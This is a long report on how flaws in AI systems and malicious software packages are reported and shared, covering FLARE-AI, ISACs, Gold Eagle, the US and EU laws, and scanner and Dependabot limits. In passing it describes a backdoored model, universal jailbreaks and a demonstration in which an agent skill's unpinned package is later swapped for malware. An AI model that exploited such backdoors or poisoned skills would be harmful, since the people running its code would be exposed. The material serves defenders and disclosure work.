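Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, when it delivered reports to only a few organisations. Nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster fixes. Its design draws on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it has a better chance of adoption than a form that researchers designed alone.

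FLARE-AI helps less with copied models. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data. If someone reported the backdoor in the invented `lark-7b`, FLARE-AI could help tell the original developer, but somebody would still have to find the medical company that had fine-tuned the model. Reports also go mainly to organisations that can fix or record a flaw, and these would have to pass the warning on to users.

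### What CERT/CC has seen

CERT/CC is better placed to do that. It belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also has an AI Security Incident Response Team. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team, says people often report an AI flaw to a single vendor without checking whether other products share it. She also thinks many flaws have gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them. This is her impression as an experienced coordinator, and Carnegie Mellon gives no case numbers to support it.

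FLARE-AI can pass reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC and the AI team then review the report and arrange disclosure with all the affected companies if they think it necessary. They can also assign CVE IDs and publish vulnerability notes for users. This could produce a warning that a scanner can match, but only if the flaw is in a package and someone adds the package's name and versions.

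Coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know early whether a flaw is already public. For example, if a jailbreak has been on social media for a week, keeping it secret protects nobody, and the affected companies need to hear about it quickly. Of the 12 systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's included a question about this.

### Is harmful behaviour a vulnerability?

Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The difference is mainly that security specialists use the first term and safety engineers use the second. However, the choice of term can determine whether a report gets into the databases that scanners read.

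Colter and colleagues describe a case involving Ray, a program that many companies use to run AI work across groups of computers. One of Ray's interfaces let people submit jobs without checking whether they had permission. Security scans left it out because of a dispute over whether this was a feature or a vulnerability. Attackers used the interface for seven months to steal data and computing power, and one estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines at almost $1 billion. If scanners had flagged the interface, companies could have restricted access to it while the dispute continued.

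Ray behaved predictably, but a language model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply on the tenth, so it has no clear boundary between working and broken. A hosted model can also change without users noticing, which may make the problem impossible to reproduce. It's also unclear whether 20 slightly different versions of a jailbreak prompt are one flaw or 20. These are good reasons for the CVE Program and NVIDIA to focus on the applications around a model. Many bug bounties also exclude harmful content. Google defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

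A narrow definition can leave a person with a serious safety problem unsure who will accept a report of it. Longpre and colleagues therefore prefer the broader word "flaw", which covers behaviour that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other harm. This allows more reports to be accepted, but people can disagree about what an implicit policy forbids.

In 2024, organisers at the hacker conference DEF CON tested a way to settle such disagreements. They gave participants a document that stated what a model was supposed to do, asked for statistical evidence of failures, and had an independent panel resolve disputes. Suppose the document specified a failure rate of no more than 1%. In 100 independent tests, a model that just met this standard would fail at least twice about 26% of the time, so two failures would prove little. Ten or more failures would be strong evidence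 of a flaw, because such a model would fail that often in fewer than one in a million sets of 100 tests. This method works well when the developer has made a measurable promise, but few promises about a model's behaviour are that precise.

AVID has stopped adding "vulnerability" records until the field agrees on a definition of the term, and for now it publishes everything new as a "report". This is a sensible compromise because people can share evidence before they agree on what to call it.

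Whether users can do anything about a problem matters more for warnings than what the problem is called. If people can get a hosted chatbot to write malware, the company that runs it has to fix it, and most users could do nothing with an advisory. A backdoor in downloadable weights calls for an advisory because only the users can delete their copies.

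## Sharing groups, government clearinghouses and the law on sharing

A company that discovers an attack often tells a few trusted organisations before it tells the public, and sometimes it never tells the public. It may share the warning through an industry group or a government office. These private warnings can arrive before any advisory and can contain details that the company wouldn't publish. But only people in the group receive them, and most developers who install packages from PyPI don't belong to one.

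### How an ISAC works

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body whose member organisations exchange information about threats. Most serve one industry, such as water, finance or healthcare. For example, eight American communications companies founded the C2 ISAC in May 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*, it is a non-profit run by a former CISA and FBI executive, and the eight companies' security chiefs form its first board.

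Suppose a bank finds a server sending passwords to an unfamiliar address. It reports this to an ISAC for banks, where analysts check the report, remove the bank's name and send the address to the other members. Those members can search their own network records for the address. ISACs also share information with each other through a national council, so a warning can reach other industries.

The sender of a warning normally attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which sets out how far a recipient may pass the information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the labels:

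| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
| --- | --- |
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A software company that receives an AMBER warning about a malicious package can tell the customers who need to protect themselves, but it needs the sender's permission to tell PyPI. GREEN allows more sharing but still rules out a public OSV record.

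The labels are a convention, not a law. They work mainly because a member who ignores them is likely to stop receiving sensitive warnings.

### Warnings that software can read

ISACs can send warnings as emails, but a large company can't search its records by hand for every suspicious address. Two standards help to automate the work: STIX, the threat format that MITRE's incident records use, and TAXII, a method by which one program can fetch STIX data from another over the web. Here is the core of an invented STIX warning, with shortened identifiers:

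```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f1c...",
  "created": "2026-06-03T10:20:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-06-03T10:20:00.000Z",
  "name": "Server that receives stolen passwords",
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'collect.example.net']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-06-03T10:20:00Z",
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--55d9..."]
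}
```

The `pattern` field specifies what a security program should look for, in this case any contact with `collect.example.net`. The last field points to the TLP:AMBER label, so recipients get the handling rule with the data.

An OSV record helps a company find a bad version among its installed packages. A STIX indicator like this one helps the company find traces of the attack itself. If the package was on a temporary build machine that no longer exists, the company's network records may still show that the machine contacted the attacker's server. A company that has been attacked needs both kinds of data, which often come from different sources.

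### Why early warnings stay inside

The first organisation to notice an attack is often a victim. It may not yet know how the attacker got in, and it may worry about lawsuits, regulators or its customers' reaction. A restrictive label lets it warn others without answering public questions. The attacker may still be in its systems and could change servers after reading a public warning. Members also have less reason to pay for an ISAC if everyone else gets the same information free.

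These are fair reasons to keep the details of a break-in private, but they don't justify withholding the name of a malicious release. In March, people downloaded the bad LiteLLM versions about 780 times a minute. If a company had noticed them half an hour before the first report to PyPI, and told only its ISAC, the downloads in that half hour would have been:

30 × 780 = 23,400

The company could have prevented many of these by emailing PyPI the package name, the version and a link to the harmful code. It could have left out any mention of a break-in and shared the remaining details only with the ISAC.

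The official wording of the labels supports this. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with agencies from several countries, allows TLP:CLEAR for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse". The name and version of a malicious release seem to meet that standard.

ISACs do publish some material. The day after that guide came out, WaterISAC, the ISAC for water utilities, summarized it on its website in *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), labeled TLP:CLEAR. But the guide was already public, so the post doesn't show that members' early warnings reach the public.

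### Public lists

Anyone can read oss-security, the mailing list where Coopersmith posted about LiteLLM in March. Under its rules, messages should be about matters that are already public or that the sender is ready to make public. A separate private list lets Linux distributions prepare fixes before an announcement, under an embargo of at most 14 days.

OpenSSF opened another public list, Siren, in May 2024. It carries information about attacks on open-source projects after disclosure, including attackers' methods and signs of infection that users can search for. An ISAC might send such information only to members, but Siren uses TLP:CLEAR, so a small company can read it and pass it to customers without asking permission.

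Attackers can read public lists, and a scanner can't reliably match a message written in ordinary English. The lists can also be slow because they depend on someone taking the time to post. The first oss-security message about LiteLLM came almost nine hours after PyPI quarantined the package.

### CISA's playbook and the frontier developers

In January 2025, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for companies that build, sell or use AI. The agency wrote it after two exercises in 2024 in which government and industry practised responding to an AI security incident. The playbook explains what information a company can volunteer about an incident or a vulnerability, and what CISA may do with it, such as checking it and sharing it with other partners. It uses Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels to control who sees a report.

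The playbook covers incidents as well as vulnerabilities, so a company could use it to report a compromised package or a tampered model. But it doesn't require anyone to report or set a deadline for CISA to warn the public.

It also needs people at CISA to handle the reports. In February 2026, the agency was still trying to refill what Cybersecurity Dive called its "depleted ranks". Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships before creating new bodies.

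Companies that train the most advanced models, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also share information through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help with the universal jailbreaks that Longpre and colleagues describe, since one developer could tell its competitors about an attack that works on all their models. The agreement is less useful for a tampered copy of an open model, because the people who downloaded it and need to delete it aren't members.

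### The plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI, to share information about AI security threats across all the critical infrastructure sectors. The plan assigned this work to the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA, together with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director.

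On 3 February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that a draft memo on setting up the AI information-sharing centre was still circulating within the government. He called it "pre-decisional" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government doesn't appear to have opened the centre since.

A private body that launched in Florida in October 2025 also uses the name AI-ISAC. It is separate from the government's plan, so an announcement from "the AI-ISAC" doesn't mean the federal centre exists.

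IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for technology companies, opposes creating a separate one for AI. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. IT-ISAC already discusses AI threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. Other ISACs do similar work and know their own industries' systems. The government can already send ISACs any information it has about AI threats.

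The government argues that AI security affects every industry at once. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. AI companies could use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators. Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel the need to build a rival group later.

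IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could take over some of its work. Its argument is still strong for attacks that merely use AI. A bank that receives a convincing phishing email needs much the same help whether a person or a language model wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on AI systems. If a bank, a hospital and a water company all downloaded the same backdoored model, each of their ISACs might have no one who could examine it. A central team of specialists could examine it once and send the result to all three.

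But that team might not need its own ISAC. It could work inside CISA or IT-ISAC and use the channels that already connect the sectors. Andersen himself said that the government didn't want to copy what private groups were doing. Either way, a two-person start-up that belongs to no ISAC would still depend on public warnings.

The government used to consult infrastructure companies through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, created in 2006, whose charter had no explicit focus on cybersecurity. It has replaced that council with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. According to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, ANCHOR-CI has four types of council and an initial term of two years, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can extend.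 Companies and officials can use it to discuss new threats and advise the department. It is a forum for consultation, so a developer who finds malware on PyPI would have no reason to report it there.

### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, particularly those that AI finds. President Trump ordered its creation in June 2026, and the administration announced its launch on 14 July. The Treasury Department leads it, with CISA and the Department of War. Taking part is voluntary, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that companies have no duty to report.

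It is meant to deal with the surge in AI-generated reports that is also straining the CVE Program. If five companies point similar AI models at the same library, they may all find the same bug. The library's volunteer maintainer then receives five reports, perhaps along with several more about bugs that don't exist. Gold Eagle is supposed to sort these out first:

1. A company or researcher sends in a report.
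2. Gold Eagle checks that the flaw is real and combines duplicate reports.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, CERT/CC's platform.
4. The coordinators contact the software's developers and help to arrange a fix.
5. The coordinators, the developers and the finder publish the details together.

Accounts differ on where a report goes first. At the launch, officials presented VINCE as the place where anyone could report a flaw to Gold Eagle, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A month later, CISA described Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel that feeds VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. For "traditional vulnerability disclosure," CISA's guidance is to "continue to use VINCE." So Gold Eagle seems to be for large volumes of AI findings, and a person with one ordinary bug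 can still go straight to VINCE.

A notice on the CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC's) *Vulnerability Reporting Form* announced that CISA would launch VINCE-NT, a successor to VINCE, on 17 September 2026. After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use VINCE-NT, though CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE. Reports from services that already send them to VINCE, such as the FLARE-AI form, might therefore reach CERT/CC without becoming CISA cases.

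Gold Eagle also aims to send information about confirmed flaws to software companies, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. In July its administrators were still building a way to do this without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A leaked list of unfixed flaws in widely used software would be very useful to attackers.

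### Does it accept malicious packages or compromised models?

The clearinghouse's stated job apparently does not include handling compromised releases. The announcement by the White House (2026) and the executive order's instructions for the clearinghouse refer only to vulnerabilities. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that companies should report an active incident through the existing incident channels. Those channels would include reports of an attack in progress through a compromised release, such as the two attacks on LiteLLM.

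The law might allow a wider scope. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes the legal definition of a security vulnerability, which covers any attribute of software that could help someone defeat a security control. A hidden password stealer is arguably such an attribute, and a backdoor that makes a coding model write insecure programs might be one too.

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendor and the finder to publish at the same time. That would not suit a malicious package, whose vendor is the attacker. It would not suit a compromised release either, because although the maintainers are innocent, people would keep installing the malware until the joint announcement.

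The reporting form has similar limits. It has fields for a product, the version the reporter tested and the conditions needed for an attack. A reporter could enter a model's name and commit hash, but can attach only one file of up to 10 megabytes. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 14 gigabytes, 1,400 times the limit. The reporter could ask CERT/CC for another way to send it.

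Gold Eagle includes developers of openly available AI models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, but officials didn't name them. The developers' role is to share the vulnerabilities they find, so their inclusion doesn't mean the clearinghouse collects warnings about bad models.

Gold Eagle could still protect people who run models. It focuses on open-source software, so an ordinary vulnerability such as the vLLM settings flaw seems to fit its scope well.

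### Doubts about Gold Eagle

A month after the launch, experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive had mixed opinions. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, saw value in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. She doubted that it could stop people from scanning the same software, because "deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers outside the clearinghouse will scan whatever they like and report directly to the maintainers.

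She was also worried that CERT/CC had too few analysts. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. That delay would make them much less useful, since attackers can now use AI to produce a working attack within minutes of learning about a flaw. In March, the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after the first attacks.

Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought AI tools had already become much better at separating real flaws from false ones, so the government's checks might be less useful than it expected. He was more enthusiastic about Gold Eagle telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them. The government knows things that a volunteer maintainer doesn't, such as which industries foreign spies are targeting.

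Private alternatives include the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat run. Stamos saw no need for the government to join them. Lorenc hoped they could all work together and agree on an order for whom to tell first. Finders will need some such agreement, because four new clearinghouses could easily recreate the duplicate reports that Gold Eagle is supposed to remove.

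The administration hadn't published enough for outsiders to judge the results. Moussouris wanted it to record a baseline early, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had made a difference.

### The American law that protects sharing

Gold Eagle and the ISACs both rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers usually call it CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA. The Act removes some of the legal risks for companies that share information, but it doesn't require them to share.

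The Act protects information about threats, which it calls cyber threat indicators, and methods of defence. Its definition of an indicator includes security vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them and the servers that control malware. The definition should therefore cover the name and hash of a compromised release, even though Gold Eagle doesn't seem to handle such releases.

WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), also from Wiley, describe the main protections:

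- People generally can't sue a company for sharing threat information in the way that the Act requires.
- Competitors can exchange it without breaking antitrust law.
- Sharing a document doesn't waive attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's legal advice confidential.
- The government must treat a company's commercial information as confidential.
- The Act overrides conflicting state laws.

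A company must also remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat before it shares a report.

The law firms disagree about whether the Act protects a company from liability when it acts on a warning, for instance by blocking a package. Wiley lists deploying defences among the protected activities. WilmerHale says that companies may operate defences on their own systems, but that the liability protection doesn't cover this. The text of the Act supports WilmerHale, because the liability section mentions only monitoring and sharing or receiving information. The Act may therefore not protect a company that mistakenly blocks a harmless package for its customers.

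The Act also requires federal agencies to set up procedures for sending information to companies. The Department of Homeland Security shared 12 million unclassified indicators and defensive measures in 2020, 40 times as many as in 2017. These totals don't show how many were useful or new to the recipients.

### An Act that keeps expiring

Congress originally gave the Act ten years, and since then has renewed it only for short periods.

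| When Congress acted | New end date |
| --- | --- |
| December 2015 | 30 September 2025 |
| Late 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| February 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Act lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The February renewal applied retroactively from the original end date. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they couldn't have known at the time that Congress would make the renewal retroactive.

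The main obstacle to a longer renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants any long-term version to include a provision on free speech. The House avoided this dispute by including an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep the extension in the final bill.

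On 30 November, the Act had 11 days left and the defence bill was unfinished. Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reported that lawmakers had three working weeks before the end of the year, after which any bill that hasn't passed must start again in the new Congress. Government funding also runs out after 11 December. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another temporary funding bill looked inevitable. Congress could use that bill to extend the Act again, as it did in September.

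A White House official said at Gold Eagle's launch that it would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act lapses. Wiley suggests that contracts between the participants could replace some of the Act's legal protection. But a contract can't easily provide an antitrust exemption or override a state law.

The public warning system for packages would suffer much less. PyPI could still quarantine a project, and OpenSSF could still publish a record of it. The developer Callum McMahon didn't need an agreement with the government to write about malware on his own laptop. The greater risk is that large companies' lawyers stop them from sharing findings, some of which would have helped everyone else.

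### Mandatory reports in the EU

The EU, by contrast, has made some reports compulsory. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, manufacturers of software and connected devices must report severe incidents that affect the product's security. They must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities, meaning those an attacker has used without the system owner's permission. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting rules started on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market.

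| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning about it | Within 24 hours of learning about it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, though it can delay this for security reasons.

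A tampered release counts as a severe incident if the Act covers the product, because the definition includes events that have led, or could lead, to malicious code in a product or in its users' systems. The Act's introduction gives the example of an attacker who puts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates. The Act is clearer on this point than the CVE rules, which leave the decision to each CNA.

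An ordinary vulnerability doesn't trigger a report until someone exploits it. When CISA assessed the vLLM flaw in June, it knew of no exploitation, so the flaw wouldn't have triggered a report.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. Where appropriate, it should tell all users, in a format software can process automatically. If the manufacturer takes too long, the national team can inform users itself. Few other rules require a company to warn people who already have a bad release.

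However, the duty to tell users has no deadline in hours, so a company could meet every deadline in the table and still warn its users too late. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker began testing stolen credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. If the Act covers LiteLLM and the company learned of the malicious release by 13:23 UTC on 21 October, when it came off PyPI, the early warning to the authorities would have been due by 13:23 the next day, and the fuller notification two days after that.

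ENISA must add some reported vulnerabilities to the European Vulnerability Database once a fix exists and the manufacturer agrees, but this rule doesn't cover severe incidents. A tampered release could therefore go through the whole reporting process without producing a public record that a scanner can match.

### Open-source projects and models under the Act

The Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a free package and earns nothing from it isn't a manufacturer and doesn't have to report, but a company that makes money from its open-source software may be a manufacturer. LiteLLM's maker offers a free package and also has business customers, so whether it counts as a manufacturer would depend on how it supplies and earns money from each edition.

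The Act puts foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software for commercial use in a separate category, "open-source software steward". A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in the software's development. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for developers, such as build servers. The Act exempts stewards from fines. The early start date for reporting applies to the article on manufacturers but not the one on stewards, so on a literal reading the stewards' duties don't begin until December 2027.

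From then on, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also tell its maintainer. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the code. This could bring maintainers many useful reports from companies that now fix their own copies quietly.

According to the Act's introduction, merely hosting software on a package registry or collaboration platform doesn't count as selling it. PyPI and Hugging Face therefore don't have a manufacturer's duties for every file that others upload. The attacker has a duty to report a typosquatting package but won't do so. The only other party that must report it is a company that accidentally builds the malware into its own product. Anyone else can voluntarily report vulnerabilities, incidents and threats under the Act.

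The Act has no separate rules for model files. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and a safetensors file contains only numbers, so a set of weights on its own may not be a product under the Act. A model that comes with scripts is more likely to count as one, but only if someone supplies it commercially.

The law is clearer when a company sells an application with a model inside. The weights are part of the product, and the Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. If the medical company from the earlier example sold software containing its fine-tune of `lark-7b`, and an attacker used the backdoor, the company would probably have to report it and warn its customers. A hobbyist who uploaded a free GGUF copy of the same model would have no such duty.

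## From a published record to the people affected

Even a company with a legal duty to warn its users has to work out who they are. Usually nobody knows who uses software from a public registry, so an advisory has to reach people through their own tools, which compare it with the software they can detect. When a tool can't detect everything, it usually reports a clean result instead of an error.

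### Why nobody can write to the victims

Anyone can install a package from PyPI without an account, so the registry receives only a request from a network address, with no name or email. The address may belong to a cloud provider that rented out the machine for a few minutes. If it belongs to a mirror, one download may serve hundreds of users whose installs PyPI doesn't record. PyPI counted 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM versions in March but had no way to contact the people who installed them.

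LiteLLM's maker can email its business customers, but people who use the free package don't have to register. Some of them have never heard of LiteLLM, because DSPy or another package installed it.

GitHub has a better chance of reaching the people affected, because it stores developers' code and has a record of who owns each repository. Its alerting tool, Dependabot, monitors more than 30 million repositories, according to GitHub. Dependabot is the closest thing packages have to a mailing list, but repository owners have to turn on much of it.

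### The route through a developer's tools

On GitHub, a warning takes this route:

1. GitHub reads the files in which a project lists its packages and builds a dependency graph from them.
2. Dependabot compares the graph with GitHub's advisories.
3. If a package matches, Dependabot alerts the people responsible for the repository.
4. If a fixed version exists, Dependabot can open a pull request, a proposed change that somebody has to accept ("merge") before it takes effect.

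GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* (2024) explains that security updates work only if the owner has turned them on, along with the dependency graph and Dependabot alerts. Malware alerts must be turned on separately. An owner who has turned on everything except malware alerts would hear about LiteLLM's database flaw but not about the March attack. When an owner turns on malware alerts, Dependabot also checks the project against older advisories, so turning them on late can still reveal a malicious package that nobody has removed.

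The graph also has to contain the package. If the files of the imaginary chatbot from the start list only DSPy, a tool that reads them may miss its dependency LiteLLM. A lock file solves this because it lists transitive dependencies too.

Teams that don't use Dependabot can run a scanner such as OSV-Scanner on a lock file or an SBOM. Douglas describes a common GitHub setup that scans every pull request and reports only the problems the change would introduce, so developers don't see the same old alerts each time. But if a project adopted a package in May and it was identified as malware in June, scans of later pull requests won't report it, because the package was there both before and after each change. A team also needs a scheduled scan of the whole project to catch such packages.

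### Copies that the scan misses

A project's files describe what its developers meant to install. The bad version may be somewhere else:

| Where the bad version is | Why a scan of the project misses it | Where to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container image | The image has its own copy of every package | The image itself, including old ones |
| Notebook | The user typed the install command into a cell | The machine that ran the notebook |
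| Temporary build machine | Someone deleted it before the scan | Build logs and network records |
| Tool that a coding agent installed | The agent didn't add it to the project | The developer's machine |
| Cache or private registry | It kept the file after the public registry removed it | The cache or registry |

Container images can keep an attack going long after the registry has stopped it. If a team built an image at noon on 24 March and the build fetched LiteLLM 1.82.8, every container the team starts from that image contains the malware and could leak any credentials the team gives it.

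Installers keep copies of downloaded packages in a cache to save time, so a machine may be able to reinstall a version that PyPI deleted a week ago. Searching the project's files for the version number won't find these copies.

Coding agents install packages that no person chose. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the company Bloom Security counted about 70 packages a month installed by AI agents on a typical company machine, and close to 350 on some developers' machines. The figures leave out the packages' own dependencies. Bloom collected the data from dozens of organisations that it hasn't shown to be typical, and it has an interest in making the problem look large. Even at a tenth of the higher rate, a developer's machine would gain about one such package a day.

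An agent's tools can also become unsafe after they pass a check at installation. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill contains a harmless script that needs a package but doesn't specify a version. When a reviewer examines the skill, the package is harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the next time the agent runs the script, the installer uv fetches it, even though the skill's own files haven't changed. Pinning the package to a specific version would have prevented this with almost no effort from the skill's author.

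### Different scanners, different answers

Two scanners can report very different vulnerabilities in the same software. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on 48 container images. Vexy reported 191 vulnerabilities, about four per image, while DepScan reported 18,680, about 389 per image. Grype and Trivy agreed more than any other pair (attackers compromised Trivy in March). Both tools reported 69% of the vulnerabilities that either one found. Most pairs agreed far less, and no group of five tools agreed on more than 3.4%.

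The longest list isn't necessarily the best, since it may include more false alarms. Churakova and colleagues measured agreement between the tools, not their accuracy. They found that the choice of vulnerability databases best explained the differences. Tools that used similar databases tended to give similar results (a correlation of 88%), while giving the tools the same SBOM increased agreement much less.

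In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) tested seven scanners on 16 SBOMs they had written, for which they knew the right answers. Several scanners failed to look up components in valid SBOMs and gave no warning. Before publication, the researchers told the developers, some of whom promptly updated their tools.

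A scanner can miss vulnerabilities when a different maker's tool wrote the SBOM. *SBOMproof* (2025) tested this by using one tool to write SBOMs of container images and another to scan them. Many combinations found no vulnerabilities at all because the two tools wrote package names differently. Tools from different makers always found fewer vulnerabilities than tools from the same maker.

Even the first step, listing a project's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), is difficult for Python projects, which include most AI software. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) concludes that none of the SBOM generators it tested was good enough for a proper vulnerability check. GitHub's generator couldn't produce an SBOM for a particular commit, so a team might scan a different version of its code from the one it runs.

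All these tests used vulnerabilities, not malicious packages. Records of malicious packages should cause fewer disagreements about versions, since many list exact version numbers or cover the whole package. But if an SBOM leaves out LiteLLM, a scanner reading it will miss the malware as well as the database flaw.

### How many alerts people act on

Developers receive a lot of automated messages. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, counted 95,516 pull requests from Dependabot in 1,462 popular repositories over ten months:

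95,516 ÷ 1,462 ÷ 10 ≈ 6.5 per repository each month

A company with a team on each project can manage that, but a volunteer with a dozen repositories would have nearly 80 a month to review, most of them routine.

Tanaka and colleagues also summarise earlier studies of what happens next. In one from 2017, Mirhosseini and Parnin found that projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, but merged only about a third of the requests. Developers worried that an update would break something, or couldn't tell what it would change. Those are sensible reasons to skip a routine update, but people who get used to ignoring the requests may also ignore an important one.

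The delays can be very long. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use Maven, the main registry for Java. It measured the time from the release of a fixed version to its adoption by projects that depend on it:

| Dependabot at the time of adoption | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| No sign of it | 110.6 days |
| Security updates | 73.2 days |
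| Version updates | 10.4 days |

Security updates were much slower than version updates, partly because a security update has to wait for an advisory, which may come out weeks after the fix. A version update offers every new release, whether or not anyone has said that it fixes a flaw. The tool doesn't explain the whole difference, since a team that sets up version updates probably cares more about staying current. Someone also still has to act on the pull request. In a sample of 31 pull requests, Dependabot had opened nine before the flaw became public, but the projects adopted the fix only afterwards.

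These are Java projects with ordinary vulnerabilities, and a malware alert may get a faster response. That response might have to come within hours to stop an attacker from using stolen credentials.

### Why an upgrade isn't enough after malware

Upgrading removes a vulnerability because the flaw is in the old code, and if nobody has exploited it, the user has nothing more to do. After malware has run, the main danger comes from what it has already stolen, and installing a clean version of LiteLLM, for example, doesn't invalidate a stolen cloud key.

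An upgrade can hide the fact that a compromised version was installed. A scanner normally checks what is installed now, so a machine that had LiteLLM 1.82.8 on Tuesday and a clean version on Wednesday passes Wednesday night's scan. If the upgrade was automatic, the owner may never get an alert.

A team that finds a bad release in its records has several jobs to do, and the order matters:

1. Disconnect the machine and avoid starting Python on it, which may set off the malware.
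2. List every credential the machine could read, such as cloud keys, passwords in settings files and tokens for publishing packages.
3. Revoke them all from a different, clean machine. Malware that is still running could steal the replacements.
4. Search the logs of each affected service for activity since the bad release arrived, because the attacker may have created new keys or accounts.
5. Rebuild the machine from a copy known to be clean. Deleting the package doesn't delete other programs that the malware installed.

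Step 3 is easy to do incompletely, as Aqua's experience with Trivy showed.

PyPI warns that attackers use stolen publishing tokens to compromise more packages, so developers who publish packages also need to check for releases they didn't make. The short-lived tokens of Trusted Publishers reduce this risk.

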